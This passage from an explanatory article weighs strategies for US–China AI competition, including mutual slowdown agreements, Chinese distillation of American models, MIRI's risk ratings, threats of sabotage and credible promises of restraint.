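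Even a modest loss of ground could change the leader's decision. In Carlsmith's example, with its invented values, an 11% chance that the agreement ends with the rival dominating the world instead of sharing it would be enough to make rushing the better choice. Leaders who believe the danger from AI is real could still refuse an agreement that seemed likely to erase their lead.

### When the rival copies

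Slowing American progress would also slow any rival that depends on copying it. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models by sending them enormous numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. In April 2026 the White House said China was doing this on an "industrial scale", according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies made a similar accusation.

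If they are right, China can't copy better models until American companies build them. The AI Futures Project also expects China to benefit from algorithms that Americans discover. It therefore thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted development, although the American lead is now only four to eight months.

The group even suggests that slowing down might increase the American lead later. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down and worked hard on security, they might reach that level with more of their lead intact. This seems plausible, but only if companies improve their security enough during the slowdown to prevent the theft rather than just delay it.

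How much China's progress depends on copying is less clear. ABP Live reports that Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, thinks Kimi K3 owes much of its success to talent, infrastructure and money, and Dean Ball also called it a genuinely capable model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. A model trained on another model's answers might not learn skills that the other model refuses to demonstrate.

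If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, a slowdown would shrink the US lead less than Sacks fears. If they rely on it only a little, they would keep improving at nearly their present speed, and Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is probably more accurate than an estimate of a year.

### Fear of lasting authoritarian rule

Many people in democratic countries fear that an authoritarian state with the best AI could dominate everyone else militarily and economically, perhaps forever. Carlsmith takes this fear seriously and thinks advocates of AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit that slowing down could make such domination more likely.

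Those who would accept that risk usually reply that extinction is worse because it is permanent, while people living under a terrible government might one day change it. They also doubt that a government could control superintelligence well enough to use it for domination. If it couldn't, winning the race would be a catastrophe for the winner too, whether that was China or the United States.

The reply is strong if the danger of extinction is high. With the invented values, the rival's world is 0.8 worse than your own, so a 10% chance of living in it is about as bad as an 8% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone should be willing to give up much of their country's lead to reduce that risk, while someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably worry more about domination by the rival. The reply is also weaker if AI could make a dictatorship permanent,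 because a government that no longer needed people's cooperation might never fall.

Fear of the rival has little effect on the decision if the agreement is fair. In the example, a country that thought a world led by its rival was as bad as extinction would need 86% confidence in the rival's restraint, up from 84%, because losing a race was already a very bad outcome. The fear matters much more if the country expects the agreement to help the rival win.

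### The view from Beijing

A country that expects to lose the race should find an agreement more attractive than the leader does. In the same example, a follower with a 20% chance of winning would get 0.16 from a race and 0.54 from holding back together. A leader with an 80% chance would get 0.42 from a race, so it has much less to gain by agreeing.

But China has reasons to suspect American motives. It calls American threats to ban or sanction its models "technological bullying" meant to contain its rise, according to ABP Live. An offer to freeze AI development in both countries while the United States is ahead might look like another attempt to contain it. Chinese officials have also warned that AI threatens security and governance, The Korea Times reports, but those concerns could include terrorism or unrest at home as well as losing control of AI.

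Chinese leaders may also make little distinction between American companies and the American government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If Chinese leaders take the same view today, a US promise that didn't cover American companies would do little to reassure them.

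China would therefore probably ask for time to catch up, access to American methods, or some guarantee against American domination. American opponents of an agreement least want to grant the first two.

### Winning first and offering terms later

Some strategists would rather build a larger lead before negotiating. In 2024 Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries the equipment to keep up. Under the plan, which Carlsmith quotes, the coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that accepted its leadership. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar proposal that year. Once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.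 In return, China would accept rules on safety and the spread of AI.

This strategy would let the leader keep its advantage without showing its secrets to a rival. But it depends on a lead large enough that the other side gives up, and a lead of four to eight months is probably too short. The coalition would also have to race through the most dangerous stage of development before it could safely slow down. The rival might attack before the coalition had won, and if the coalition did win, it would have the power of a single dominant enforcer.

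Amodei's September 2026 essay calls for global cooperation and gives more weight to restraint. A coalition could try to combine the two approaches by slowing its own companies while restricting its rivals' access to chips. But the more it slowed down, the more it would depend on those restrictions to stay ahead, and the less reason China would have to believe that the coalition's offer to cooperate was sincere.

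MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares an American race for control with three other strategies and rates the risk of each:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
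| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

People who already favour a halt made these ratings, which assume that the halt works. A halt that failed after the United States had given up its lead would be much riskier than the first row suggests. The paper says that a halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of attack could slow AI progress on all sides without a treaty. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a country that tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

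The leader would not have to share any secrets or trust its rival to keep a promise. Carlsmith sees some advantage in this arrangement because it could arise from ordinary competition, without anyone designing it. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because a country that learned to defend its data centres could ignore the threat.

Countries would also have to see each other's projects clearly enough to know when to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that security would have to be good enough to keep AI away from terrorists, yet weak enough to let rival governments observe and sabotage projects. That may be possible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in a few large buildings. If better algorithms let a project use fewer chips, it would be harder to find, which would hinder sabotage as well as inspection. A government might then attack a harmless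 site by mistake, or attack early for fear of soon losing sight of the real one.

Threats of sabotage seem more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one, because under an agreement both countries would at least have decided in advance what counted as a violation.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

Patell and Guest suggest another way to reduce fear. The United States could keep its lead and continue to develop powerful AI while showing that it would never use it to threaten another country's survival. They call this restraint, but it is different from capability restraint. They want to make a frightened rival less likely to start a war to stop American progress.

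The difficulty is making the promise believable. Patell and Guest describe two problems:

- **Power shift.** Penalties that would deter the United States today might mean little to it once it had overwhelming power. An aggressive government could act peacefully until then and break its promise afterwards.
- **Type shift.** Even if the current leaders are sincere, new leaders may want different things, and the same leaders may change their minds once domination becomes possible.

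A public promise works partly because breaking it would damage a country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this risk would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain from it, and a country strong enough to ignore everyone else might not need a good reputation. Stronger commitments would make abuse difficult or impossible, perhaps by limiting what the AI systems could do, but the most effective ones depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

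Even an imperfect promise might be enough to prevent an attack, though, because a rival can't be certain that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, that the United States would get it first or that it would want to destroy anyone. The promise might also have to last only until the rival caught up. There is some precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

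Self-restraint of this kind wouldn't slow AI development or lower the risk of losing control of it, so it can't replace an agreement, but it could make one somewhat easier to reach. In Carlsmith's example, if American promises raised the value of an American-led world to China from 0.2 to 0.5, China would need to be 79% confident in American restraint instead of 84%, assuming even odds in a race. That improvement is small, but the United States could start working on it before China agreed to anything and without giving up its lead.
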